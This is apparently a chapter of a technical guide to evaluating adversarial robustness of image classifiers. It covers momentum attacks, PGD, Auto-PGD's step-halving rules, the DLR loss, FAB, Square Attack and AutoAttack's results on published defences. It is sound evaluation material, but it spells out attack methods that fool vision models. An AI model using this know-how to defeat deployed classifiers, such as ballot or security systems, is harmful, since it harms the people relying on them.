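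### The transfer experiments

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial images on a network she has and submits them to another that she can't inspect. Dong and colleagues tested such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16/255, with ten iterations and μ = 1. They used seven networks, four with ordinary training and three with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images computed on other networks to the training data. The table gives success rates for images computed on Inception v3, one of the four ordinarily trained networks.

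| Network under test | FGSM | Iterative attack without momentum | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Three networks with ensemble adversarial training | 4.8–11.3% | 4.1–7.5% | 7.8–15.2% |

Momentum roughly doubled the success of the iterative attack on every unseen network. Without momentum, the iterative attack transferred less well than a single FGSM step, and its transfer success fell with more iterations. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, because the attack finds a weakness in one network that other networks don't share. MIM's transfer success stayed high over all ten iterations. Dong and colleagues also varied μ from 0 to 2 and found that transfer worked best at about 1.

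"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" reports that successive updates point in more similar directions with momentum, which could help the attack avoid weaknesses specific to the source model. The paper also mentions that MIM's perturbations have a larger L2 norm, which may itself help them transfer. They are larger because each of the T steps changes a pixel by ε/T, so a pixel that keeps reversing direction ends close to its original value, while one that keeps its direction ends at the edge of the ε-ball. The main experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

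Transfer improved further when the attack targeted several networks at once by averaging their logits. MIM images made against three ordinary networks fooled a held-out fourth, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% without momentum. The best result on a held-out network with ensemble adversarial training was 40.3%, up from 18.7%.

This combination won both attack contests at NIPS 2017, one for causing any error and one for producing a chosen wrong label. The organisers ran each attack's images through all the submitted defences, so the contests rewarded attacks that transfer between models. For the first contest, Dong and colleagues computed their images on eight networks at once, with ten iterations and μ = 1.

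Momentum made almost no difference in white-box attacks on a single network. It left the success rate unchanged on two networks and lowered it by 0.1 percentage points, or one image in 1,000, on the other two. The attack succeeded on nearly every image with or without momentum, so momentum could hardly have helped. It did help in some white-box attacks on several networks at once. When Dong and colleagues averaged the losses of three networks, with Inception v3 held out, momentum raised success on the attacked networks from 93.8% to 97.0%. When they averaged the logits instead, the attack without momentum already succeeded on 99.7% of images, and momentum did not improve on that.

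Yin and colleagues later ran PGD under the same conditions. On the network used to compute the images, PGD's success rate was between 97.3% and 99.8%, compared with 99.5% to 100% for MIM. When images computed on Inception v3 were transferred to Inception v4, PGD succeeded on 18.9% and MIM on 54.3%. An advantage in transfer is little evidence that MIM will also lower white-box robust accuracy further than PGD, though evaluators who know MIM as the stronger attack from results like these may expect it to.

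### MIM and PGD on adversarially trained networks

Networks that withstand some attacks are a better test because the white-box results on them can differ. In *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the basic iterative method, MIM and PGD at ε = 8/255, each with ten steps of ε/10. The table gives the robust accuracy of five adversarially trained networks from their comparison. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

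| Network | Basic iterative method | MIM | PGD | PGD minus MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.8% | 37.6% | 30.2% | −7.4 points |
| SVHN | 44.3% | 47.9% | 39.9% | −8.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, network 1 | 32.2% | 32.5% | 37.8% | +5.3 points |
| CIFAR-100, network 2 | 29.0% | 29.8% | 35.7% | +5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, network 3 | 31.3% | 32.2% | 37.7% | +5.5 points |

PGD is clearly stronger than MIM on the first two networks and clearly weaker on the other three. Momentum is unlikely to be the reason, because the basic iterative method, which has no momentum, gives results close to MIM's and slightly better on all five networks. PGD differs from both in its random start.

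PGD's short travel distance probably explains much of its weakness on the CIFAR-100 networks. Ten steps of ε/10 move a pixel value by at most ε, which is enough to reach the edge of the ball from the clean image but often not from a random start. If the best change is +ε for every pixel, PGD reaches 0.75ε on average and, under a linear approximation, gets only three quarters of the possible increase in the loss. A large enough step would let PGD reach the edge from any start.

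The CIFAR-10 and SVHN results need another explanation, since PGD was the stronger attack there even though the distance travelled was short. Perhaps the gradient at the clean image was a poor guide on these networks, so starting from a different point helped. Wang and colleagues' figures aren't enough to confirm this.

*Trans-defense* (2025) also reports both attacks on adversarially trained networks. Accuracy was lower under MIM than under PGD on CIFAR-10 (58.8% versus 64.8%) and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images (70.8% versus 75.8%), but higher on MNIST (91.8% versus 82.8%). These figures deserve little weight because single-step FGSM lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 61.7%, further than PGD did, which suggests that the PGD attack had poor settings.

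Neither comparison gives a reliable estimate of momentum's effect. The gaps between PGD and MIM are large, at five to nine points, but which attack is stronger depends on the network, and the starting point and step size can explain much of the difference. The comparison between MIM and the basic iterative method in Wang and colleagues' results isolates momentum best, and there momentum weakened the attack by 0.3 to 3.6 points.

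Momentum may work better with other step sizes, since a step of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the best results in Croce and Hein's comparison. Their attack differs from MIM as Dong and colleagues defined it, because it averages over past steps instead of adding up normalised gradients, and it projects onto the ε-ball. The result therefore supports momentum in general more than it supports MIM.

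### Whether MIM belongs in a white-box ensemble

MIM normally follows gradients of the same cross-entropy loss as PGD, but it takes a different path. When the loss surface has many separate maxima, MIM can end at a different one from PGD. It can therefore break images that PGD misses, even if it is weaker overall.

MIM needs one gradient computation per step, like PGD, and accumulating the gradients takes almost no time. A 40-step run adds only 2% to the computation in an evaluation that already uses 20 PGD runs of 100 steps each.

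In Wang and colleagues' results for the first CIFAR-100 network, accuracy was 37.8% under PGD and 32.5% under MIM, so MIM must have broken some images that PGD missed, amounting to at least 5.3% of the test set. But the basic iterative method broke slightly more images than MIM, so most of that gain was probably available without momentum. On the CIFAR-10 network, where PGD was stronger, the separate accuracies don't show whether MIM broke any image that PGD missed.

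The main argument against relying on MIM is that it fails where PGD fails. If the gradient has rounded to zero, dividing it by its norm can't recover it, and accumulating zeros gives the attack no direction. This is why momentum made no difference to Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack on Atzmon and colleagues' network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a similar failure on classifiers of ballot marks, where cross-entropy versions of PGD, MIM and APGD all left accuracy far too high. PGD and MIM depend on the same gradients, so agreement between their results isn't independent confirmation.

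MIM in its original form also gains nothing from restarts, because it starts from the clean image and so takes the same path every time on a deterministic model. Adding a random start solves this, but the attack is then PGD with momentum, which APGD already provides. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that APGD includes a momentum term that ordinary PGD lacks.

Evaluations differ on whether they include MIM. *DRIFT* lists it alongside PGD and AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) leaves it out of its per-example ensemble, which consists of FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and the margin loss. It reports AutoAttack separately.

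An evaluator can test whether MIM adds anything to PGD on her own network by attacking the images that PGD failed to break, once with MIM and once with another PGD restart of the same length. If MIM breaks more of them than the restart does, the gain comes from momentum or from starting at the clean image. Otherwise, she can use the computation for an attack with a different loss.

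## Auto-PGD and the difference-of-logits-ratio loss

With momentum, the evaluator still has to choose a step size and a loss. Croce and Hein tried to make both choices safer with their Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size, and their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

Croce and Hein find three faults in ordinary PGD. It uses a fixed step size, which strongly affects the result. It ignores the iteration budget, so its 30th step is the same whether 10 or 970 more will follow. It also doesn't react to progress, and keeps the same step size even after the loss has stopped rising.

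No fixed step size suits every case. In an earlier paper, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), Croce and Hein tried six step sizes for L∞ attacks and settled on ε/10, whereas ε/4 with momentum did best in their later tests. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports an even less suitable step size on tabular security data, where PGD was weaker than single-step FGSM at 0.01 and overtook it only at 0.05 or more. The paper recommends dividing each ε by the number of iterations, which seems the wrong remedy because 0.01 was already the largest ε divided by that number, and smaller values of ε would give even smaller steps.

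### How APGD moves

APGD starts with a step size of η = 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one face of the ball to the other. Each iteration takes an ordinary projected step to an intermediate point z, then mixes that step with the previous movement:

zᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + 0.75 · (zᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹))

Under an L2 limit, APGD uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign. Unlike MIM, APGD carries over a quarter of the previous movement, including its size.

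In the earlier example, with ε = 8 and the highest loss at a change of +5, plain PGD with a step of 16 jumps between +8 and −8 forever. With the same step size, if APGD has been resting at +8, it moves to −4, then to +2, then back to +8. It covers more of the range, but it can't settle near +5 until the step shrinks.

### When APGD halves the step

APGD reviews its step size at checkpoints, which are fixed fractions of the iteration budget. The fractions start at p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

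pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each gap is therefore 3% of the budget shorter than the one before, until it reaches 6%. For 100 iterations, this gives eight checkpoints.

| Checkpoint (iteration) | 22 | 41 | 57 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since the previous checkpoint | 22 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Rises in the loss needed to keep the step size | 17 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

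At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step there.

The second condition detects cycles that the first one misses. An attack that repeats three small rises and one large fall in the loss meets the 75% requirement exactly but makes no net progress. After APGD halves the step size, the second condition does not apply for one period, which gives the smaller step time to find a better point.

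After each halving, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the final iterations use a step of ε/64, which is an eighth of a pixel level at ε = 8/255.

Implementations can differ slightly. The attack library Torchattacks also halves the step when exactly 75% of the steps raised the loss, so the 16-step period needs 13 rises instead of 12 to pass this check.

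Take an invented run of 100 iterations with ε = 8. By iteration 70, APGD has halved the step twice, from 16 to 4, and the best loss so far is 0.90. It leaves the step unchanged at that checkpoint. The next ten steps give these losses:

| Iteration | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 76 | 77 | 78 | 79 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
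| Change | | rise | rise | fall | rise | rise | fall | rise | fall | rise | fall |

Only six of the ten steps raised the loss, and eight were needed to keep the step size at 4. APGD therefore halves the step size to 2 and returns to the image from iteration 79, which had the best loss so far. The second condition for halving did not hold, because the best loss had improved from 0.90 to 0.94, but either condition is enough. The frequent falls in loss suggest that steps of 4 were overshooting a maximum that steps of 2 may be able to approach.

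### A longer run is a different attack

Because APGD's checkpoints depend on the iteration budget, the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. The longer run reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 220, so after 100 iterations it is still exploring with steps of 2ε. Plotting robust accuracy against the number of iterations therefore requires a separate APGD run for each budget.

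Croce and Hein tested budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method or TRADES, another form of adversarial training. With a larger budget, the loss rose more slowly but ended higher. At every budget, APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss than PGD with momentum at any of seven fixed step sizes, and it almost always gave a lower robust accuracy.

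### Removing the scale of the logits

APGD can follow any loss. Croce and Hein's own, the DLR loss, divides the margin by a second difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here z_π₁ is the largest logit of all and z_π₃ the third largest, with the correct class included in the ranking.

Adding a constant c to every logit changes neither difference, because c cancels in both. Multiplying every logit by a positive number a leaves their order unchanged and multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a, so a cancels.

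The table evaluates the three losses on four logits, with the first class correct.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 2, 0 | 0.33 | −1 | −0.25 |
| The same plus 10: 16, 15, 12, 10 | 0.33 | −1 | −0.25 |
| The same times 100: 600, 500, 200, 0 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | −100 | −0.25 |

When the classification is correct, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, because the second-largest logit can't be lower than the third-largest. The loss becomes positive only when another class has a higher logit than the correct one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves that neither the margin loss nor DLR is ever higher for a correct prediction than for a misclassification. Cross-entropy can be higher for the correct prediction, as in Robey and colleagues' ten-class example.

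The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. For a correctly classified image with runner-up r and third-placed class s, differentiating the DLR loss gives these weights on the logit gradients:

- correct class: −(z_r − z_s) / (z_y − z_s)²
- runner-up: +1 / (z_y − z_s)
- third class: −(z_y − z_r) / (z_y − z_s)²

For logits of 6, 5, 2 and 0, with the first belonging to the correct class, the difference-of-logits-ratio loss gives the three largest logits weights of −3/16, +4/16 and −1/16. The margin loss would use −1, +1 and 0. Croce and Hein intended the denominator to push the runner-up's logit towards that of the correct class and away from the third, which biases the attack towards changing the label.

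The difference-of-logits-ratio loss can work poorly when the correct class's logit is far above the others and the next two are close together. For example, if the correct class has a logit of 6 and the others have 2.1, 2 and 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to the three largest logits is about −0.006, +0.25 and −0.24. The attack then mostly widens the gap between the second and third logits and does little to directly lower the correct class's logit.

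That may be why DLR works better when cross-entropy is used at the start. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, used cross-entropy in the short initialisation before APGD's main loop and DLR in the loop itself. On all 12 networks they tested, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points more than DLR alone, in almost the same running time. The reverse order was weaker wherever they tried it.

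### The targeted form and the number of classes

To push an image towards a chosen wrong class t, Croce and Hein replace the runner-up in the numerator with t and change the denominator:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The old denominator would fail whenever the target is the third-placed class. Suppose the logits are again 6, 5, 2 and 0, and the target is the class with a logit of 2. The numerator and the old denominator are both 6 − 2, so the loss is −1. If the attack raises the target's logit to 3, both become 6 − 3 and the loss is still −1. The loss is constant, so its gradient is zero.

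Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this. Raising the target's logit now increases the loss, which the attack maximizes, from −4/5 (−0.8) to −3/4.5 (about −0.67). The new form is still unaffected by shifting or rescaling the logits.

The untargeted loss needs at least three classes because it uses the third-largest logit, and the targeted loss needs at least four. Neither is defined for two classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* drops the denominator for its two-class ballot classifiers. This leaves the untargeted margin loss, which the paper still calls a version of DLR. A two-class result labelled "APGD-DLR" may therefore come from APGD with the margin loss, which lacks DLR's protection against rescaling.

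*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) uses the same shortened loss instead of cross-entropy, because APGD with cross-entropy left one network above 0% robust accuracy at ε = 255/255, even after extensive tuning. At that ε, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so robust accuracy should be 0% for any classifier that can return a wrong label, and any remaining accuracy is due to the attack failing.

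### Three losses on 43 networks

Croce and Hein compared APGD with ordinary PGD on 43 deterministic networks trained for L∞ robustness. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. Of the six PGD versions, the one with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

| | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
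|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4: average robust accuracy | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD: average robust accuracy | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |
| Networks on which APGD beat all six versions of PGD | 32 of 43 | 37 of 43 | 35 of 43 |

The last row is a demanding test because an evaluator would need six times the computation to find the best version of PGD for each network.

APGD does worse than PGD mainly on networks with masked gradients, where constant steps of 2ε work best. On a network that Zhang and Wang published in 2019, accuracy under cross-entropy attacks was 66.50% for PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, 62.03% for APGD, and 57.31% for PGD without momentum and a step of 2ε. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search. If the local gradients are misleading, they lead the attack to a poor region, and halving the step confines it there.

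### How much error comes from the loss

The averages suggest that the loss is the larger source of error. For PGD with a step size of ε/4, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers average accuracy by 4.42 points. Keeping cross-entropy and replacing PGD with APGD lowers it by only 0.84 points.

But three networks account for about three quarters of the 4.42 points. Two are the networks on which cross-entropy had already failed badly: Pang and colleagues' network without adversarial training and Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The third is an MNIST network from Taghanaki and colleagues, where changing the loss lowers accuracy from 20.27% to zero. Across the other 40 networks, changing the loss lowers average accuracy by 1.15 points, and changing the step rule lowers it by 0.99.

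On most networks, the loss and the step size have similarly small effects. The errors large enough to make a broken defence look strong come mostly from the loss. Pang and colleagues' network, for example, still has 85.58% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, but close to zero with the margin loss.

The margin loss and DLR also have similar averages but differ on individual networks. Under PGD with a step of ε/4, the average accuracy is 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. The margin loss gives the lower accuracy on 37 of the 43 networks, DLR does on five, and they tie on one, but in four of DLR's five wins the gap is more than four points.

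When each loss is used with its best attack version, the margin loss leaves a network's accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR does, and never more than 5 points lower. The 21-point gap comes from a network by Wang and Zhang, which kept 56.71% accuracy under the margin loss and 35.15% under DLR. DLR is the safer choice for an evaluator who can use only one of these losses, because it is slightly weaker on most networks but avoids a very large error on a few.

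The effectiveness of the DLR loss depends on the step size. On Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 left 50.03% robust accuracy under DLR, almost ten points more than under the margin loss. A step of 2ε reduced the DLR figure to 44.45%, and APGD reached about the same level without tuning. APGD also improves the average result most for DLR, by 1.94 points, compared with 0.96 for the margin loss. Croce and Hein's APGD and DLR loss therefore work better together than their separate effects suggest.

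### Newer networks

The 43 networks date from 2020 or earlier, and several were broken defences. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, using 29 leading adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The step rule made little difference on these networks. With cross-entropy, APGD lowered accuracy by an average of 0.18 points more than PGD, and by at most 0.41 points more.

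The choice of loss still mattered somewhat. On the 18 CIFAR networks, APGD with DLR lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points more than APGD with cross-entropy. On seven of the 11 ImageNet networks, however, DLR was weaker than cross-entropy, by up to 0.8 points. The margin loss beat DLR on 24 of the 29 networks, usually by a fraction of a point. It had also beaten DLR on most of the older networks.

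Later attacks have kept parts of APGD's step schedule. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) changes the update direction but keeps APGD's conditions for halving the step size. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two attacks whose step size also starts at 2ε but shrinks on a fixed schedule, regardless of the loss. GAMA-PGD divides the step size by ten at iterations 60 and 85 of 100, and the Margin Decomposition attack lowers it smoothly to zero in each stage. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, places APGD's targeted and untargeted versions at or near the top for L∞ attacks.

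Xie and colleagues found a loss that beat all three on each of their networks, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. It is the largest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability. Probability differences had done badly in Carlini and Wagner's tests, but adversarially trained networks are usually less confident, so their probabilities give the attack a usable gradient. On a very confident network, the new loss's gradient would vanish, as cross-entropy's does.

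## AutoAttack: its four attacks and what they found

Auto-PGD fails with any loss if the model's gradients don't lead towards an error. Croce and Hein therefore combined two versions of it with FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which tries random changes without computing gradients. AutoAttack runs all four with fixed settings and counts the model as robust on an example only if all four attacks fail.

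### FAB: finding the nearest boundary

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is a minimum-norm attack, which means it looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The evaluator counts the image as broken if that perturbation is no larger than ε. Croce and Hein introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

Each iteration treats the logits as linear around the current image x. For a wrong class t, let m(x) = z_t − z_y be its margin over the correct class. Under the linear approximation, the boundary between the two classes is a hyperplane, the set of images x′ for which

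m(x) + ∇m(x) · (x′ − x) = 0

The distance from x to this hyperplane is |m(x)| / ‖∇m(x)‖. The norm in the denominator is L2 for L2 perturbations but L1 for L∞ perturbations. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 logits and the margin's gradient with respect to three pixel values is (3, −1, 1). The L1 norm of this gradient is 5, so the L∞ distance is 2/5, or 0.4. Changing the pixel values by +0.4, −0.4 and +0.4 raises the margin by 2.

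FAB moves the image to the nearest point on the hyperplane that has valid pixel values. If one value reaches the end of the pixel range, the others move further to compensate. FAB has no step size to tune because the distance to the boundary determines how far the image moves.

Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies both the lead and the gradient by 100, so the distance stays the same. FAB therefore avoids the rounding problem that cross-entropy has on very confident networks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples* shows this on the CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues trained without adversarial training. PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy at ε = 8/255. Dividing the logits by a million lowered that to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it further to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% on the original logits without tuning.

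### How FAB shrinks the perturbation

Repeated projection finds a boundary quickly, but not necessarily at a point close to the original image. FAB corrects for this by also projecting the original image x₀ onto the same hyperplane and mixing the two results:

x_new = (1 − α) · (x + 1.05δ) + α · (x₀ + 1.05δ₀)

Here δ is the shortest move from the current image to the hyperplane, and δ₀ is the shortest move from the original. The factor of 1.05, which Croce and Hein used on MNIST and CIFAR-10, moves the image slightly past the estimated boundary. The weight α is ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), capped at 0.1, so the original has less influence when the current image is close to the boundary.

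If the new image fools the model, FAB records it and then moves 10% of the way back to the original. The next iteration starts from there and searches for another misclassified image closer to the original.

Suppose an attack runs for three iterations on an image with two pixel values, a and b. The original image is at (0, 0), the current one is at (7, −1), and the boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 25. The point on the line closest to the original is (3, 4), at an L2 distance of 5.

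| Iteration | Starts at | Adversarial example | L2 distance from the original | After the step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7.00, −1.00) | (7.52, 0.73) | 7.56 | (6.77, 0.66) |
| 2 | (6.77, 0.66) | (6.73, 1.25) | 6.85 | (6.06, 1.12) |
| 3 | (6.06, 1.12) | (6.08, 1.74) | 6.33 | (5.47, 1.57) |

The adversarial examples move along the line towards (3, 4), and the perturbation shrinks each time. An attack that stopped at the first error would give a distance of 7.56. With that attack, the image would count as robust at ε = 6.5, but FAB would break it in the third iteration.

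After its last iteration, FAB searches the segment between the best adversarial example and the original. It uses the margins at both ends to estimate where the label changes, classifies the image at that point, and replaces one of the ends with that point. Three such steps need only three extra forward passes.

Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five values of ε, giving each attack 100 restarts. Under L∞ limits, FAB reduced average accuracy to 45.47% and PGD to 46.07%. The gap was much larger under L2 limits, where FAB reduced it to 35.57% and PGD to 44.94%, partly because PGD's gradients failed on an MNIST network trained for L∞ robustness. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger under both norms.

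### Square Attack: random patches without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, search for adversarial examples by trial and error. The attack needs only the scores that the model returns. Under an L∞ limit, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, changing each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a random position for a square patch. For each colour, draw a random sign and set the change throughout the patch to +ε or −ε.
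3. Clip to the valid pixel range and run the model on the result.
4. Keep the patch if it reduces the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival. Otherwise, restore the previous image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

If the correct class leads by 1.2 logits, the attack discards a patch that raises the lead to 1.4 and keeps one that lowers it to 0.9. The next patch then has to bring the lead below 0.9 to be kept.

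The patches shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. For CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixel images, AutoAttack's settings give these sizes:

| Queries (approximate) | 1–10 | 11–50 | 51–200 | 201–1,000 | 1,001–2,000 | 2,001–4,000 | 4,001–5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Side of the square, in pixels | 29 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

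The schedule is designed for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops after 5,000 and does not shorten the schedule to fit. The attack therefore never reaches the final stages, in which the squares are 3 and 2 pixels wide.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because many image classifiers begin with convolutional filters, which process small square regions. A patch affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole region. A 6 by 6 square covers 16 regions of 3 by 3 pixels, while a 4 by 9 rectangle of the same area covers 14 and a 2 by 18 strip covers none.

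They tested the design on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50. The attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91.

The attack works differently under an L2 limit, because a larger change in one part of the image leaves a smaller allowance for the rest. It picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed allowance to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

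### Where random search beats gradients

Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but it can be far stronger when gradients are unreliable. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network for L∞ robustness, and its gradients were masked under L2 attacks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it at an L2 limit of 2.5, accuracy was 69.2% after one run of PGD and still 36.0% after 100 runs, but a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

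Logit pairing gave a similar result. On an MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing, accuracy under PGD fell from 62.4% with one run to 4.1% with 10,000 runs. One run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 6.1%. On a network trained with a related defence, logit squeezing, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 5.0% for 10,000 runs of PGD.

Square Attack can outperform white-box attacks even when the defence isn't broken. On an MNIST network adversarially trained with TRADES, it lowered accuracy to 92.58%, while the best earlier white-box result was 93.33%. This took 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image, 200 times AutoAttack's limit.

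### The standard configuration

The standard version of AutoAttack for L∞ and L2 limits runs the attacks in this order:

| Order | Attack | Runs per image | Budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD with cross-entropy, accepting any wrong class | 1 | 100 iterations |
| 2 | APGD with the targeted DLR loss | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
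| 4 | Square Attack, accepting any wrong class | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. This covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes, but leaves out 990 on ImageNet. Targeted FAB uses the target only to choose which boundary to approach, and any misclassification it finds along the way counts as a success.

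The released code first classifies the unaltered images and removes those the model gets wrong. Each attack then runs only on the images that all earlier attacks failed to break, and the evaluation ends early if none remain. On a deterministic model, this filtering saves time without changing what the score measures.

Because of the filtering, the accuracy the program logs after each attack is the accuracy against all the attacks run so far. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, FAB alone leaves 44.75% accuracy, but the log can't show more than 44.28% after FAB because targeted APGD has already lowered the accuracy to that level. To get separate figures, an evaluator has to use another function, which runs each attack on the full set.

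The code also offers two other versions:

- "Plus" keeps all the standard attacks but gives APGD with cross-entropy five runs. It adds five runs each of untargeted APGD-DLR and untargeted FAB.
- "Rand", for randomised models, runs APGD once with cross-entropy and once with the untargeted DLR loss. It averages each gradient over 20 computations to reduce the effect of the model's randomness.

The "rand" version of AutoAttack omits FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can make them fail. It also omits Square Attack, although Croce and Hein report results for it in seven of their nine tests of randomised models. If a paper on a randomised defence says only that it used "AutoAttack", readers therefore can't tell which attacks were run.

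### Why targeted runs replaced restarts

AutoAttack originally used untargeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB, with five restarts each. It switched to targeted versions in August 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack*, a copy of the project's documentation in an index of open-source software. Earlier papers may therefore report AutoAttack scores from a different ensemble.

One reason for the change to targeted FAB was that untargeted FAB scales poorly with the number of classes. Untargeted FAB computes the gradient of every logit at each iteration to find the nearest decision boundary, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation and memory on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. Targeted FAB needs only the gradient of one logit difference, regardless of the number of classes.

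The targeted attacks were also usually stronger. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs with nine targeted ones:

| | APGD-DLR | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: targeted version stronger | 35 of 36 networks | 29 of 32 networks |
| Largest gain from targeting on these datasets | 12.5 points | 4.7 points |
| MNIST: untargeted version stronger | 6 of 9 networks | 8 of 9 networks |

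The comparison favours the targeted attacks because they use nine runs instead of five, and so more computation. The extra runs may explain some of the smaller gains, which for APGD-DLR were often two or three points, but are unlikely to explain the largest. On a CIFAR-10 network by Kim and Wang, accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted APGD-DLR and 35.93% under the targeted version. Targeting forces the attack to try other classes, where untargeted runs can keep approaching the same unsuitable one.

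The MNIST results did not change Croce and Hein's choice, because Square Attack was at least as strong as both targeted attacks on all nine MNIST networks. They kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted because the untargeted form is widely used and gave the best results on randomised defences.

### The test on 49 deterministic models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, 43 trained for L∞ robustness and six for L2. They used the same settings for every model and attacked the full test set, except on ImageNet, where they attacked 1,000 images.

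AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The median reduction was 3.9 points, so the typical published evaluation was somewhat too generous. About a quarter were badly wrong, with reductions of more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those.

The published scores are not perfectly comparable with the new ones. Some were measured on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks because the originals weren't available. The largest reduction, from 64.25% to zero, is for a retrained version of Taghanaki and colleagues' MNIST network. But most of the other large reductions are for the original networks, so retraining can't explain the overall pattern.

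Some of the errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, Zhang and Xu's had the highest published robust accuracy, at 68.7%. AutoAttack lowered it to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much older network.

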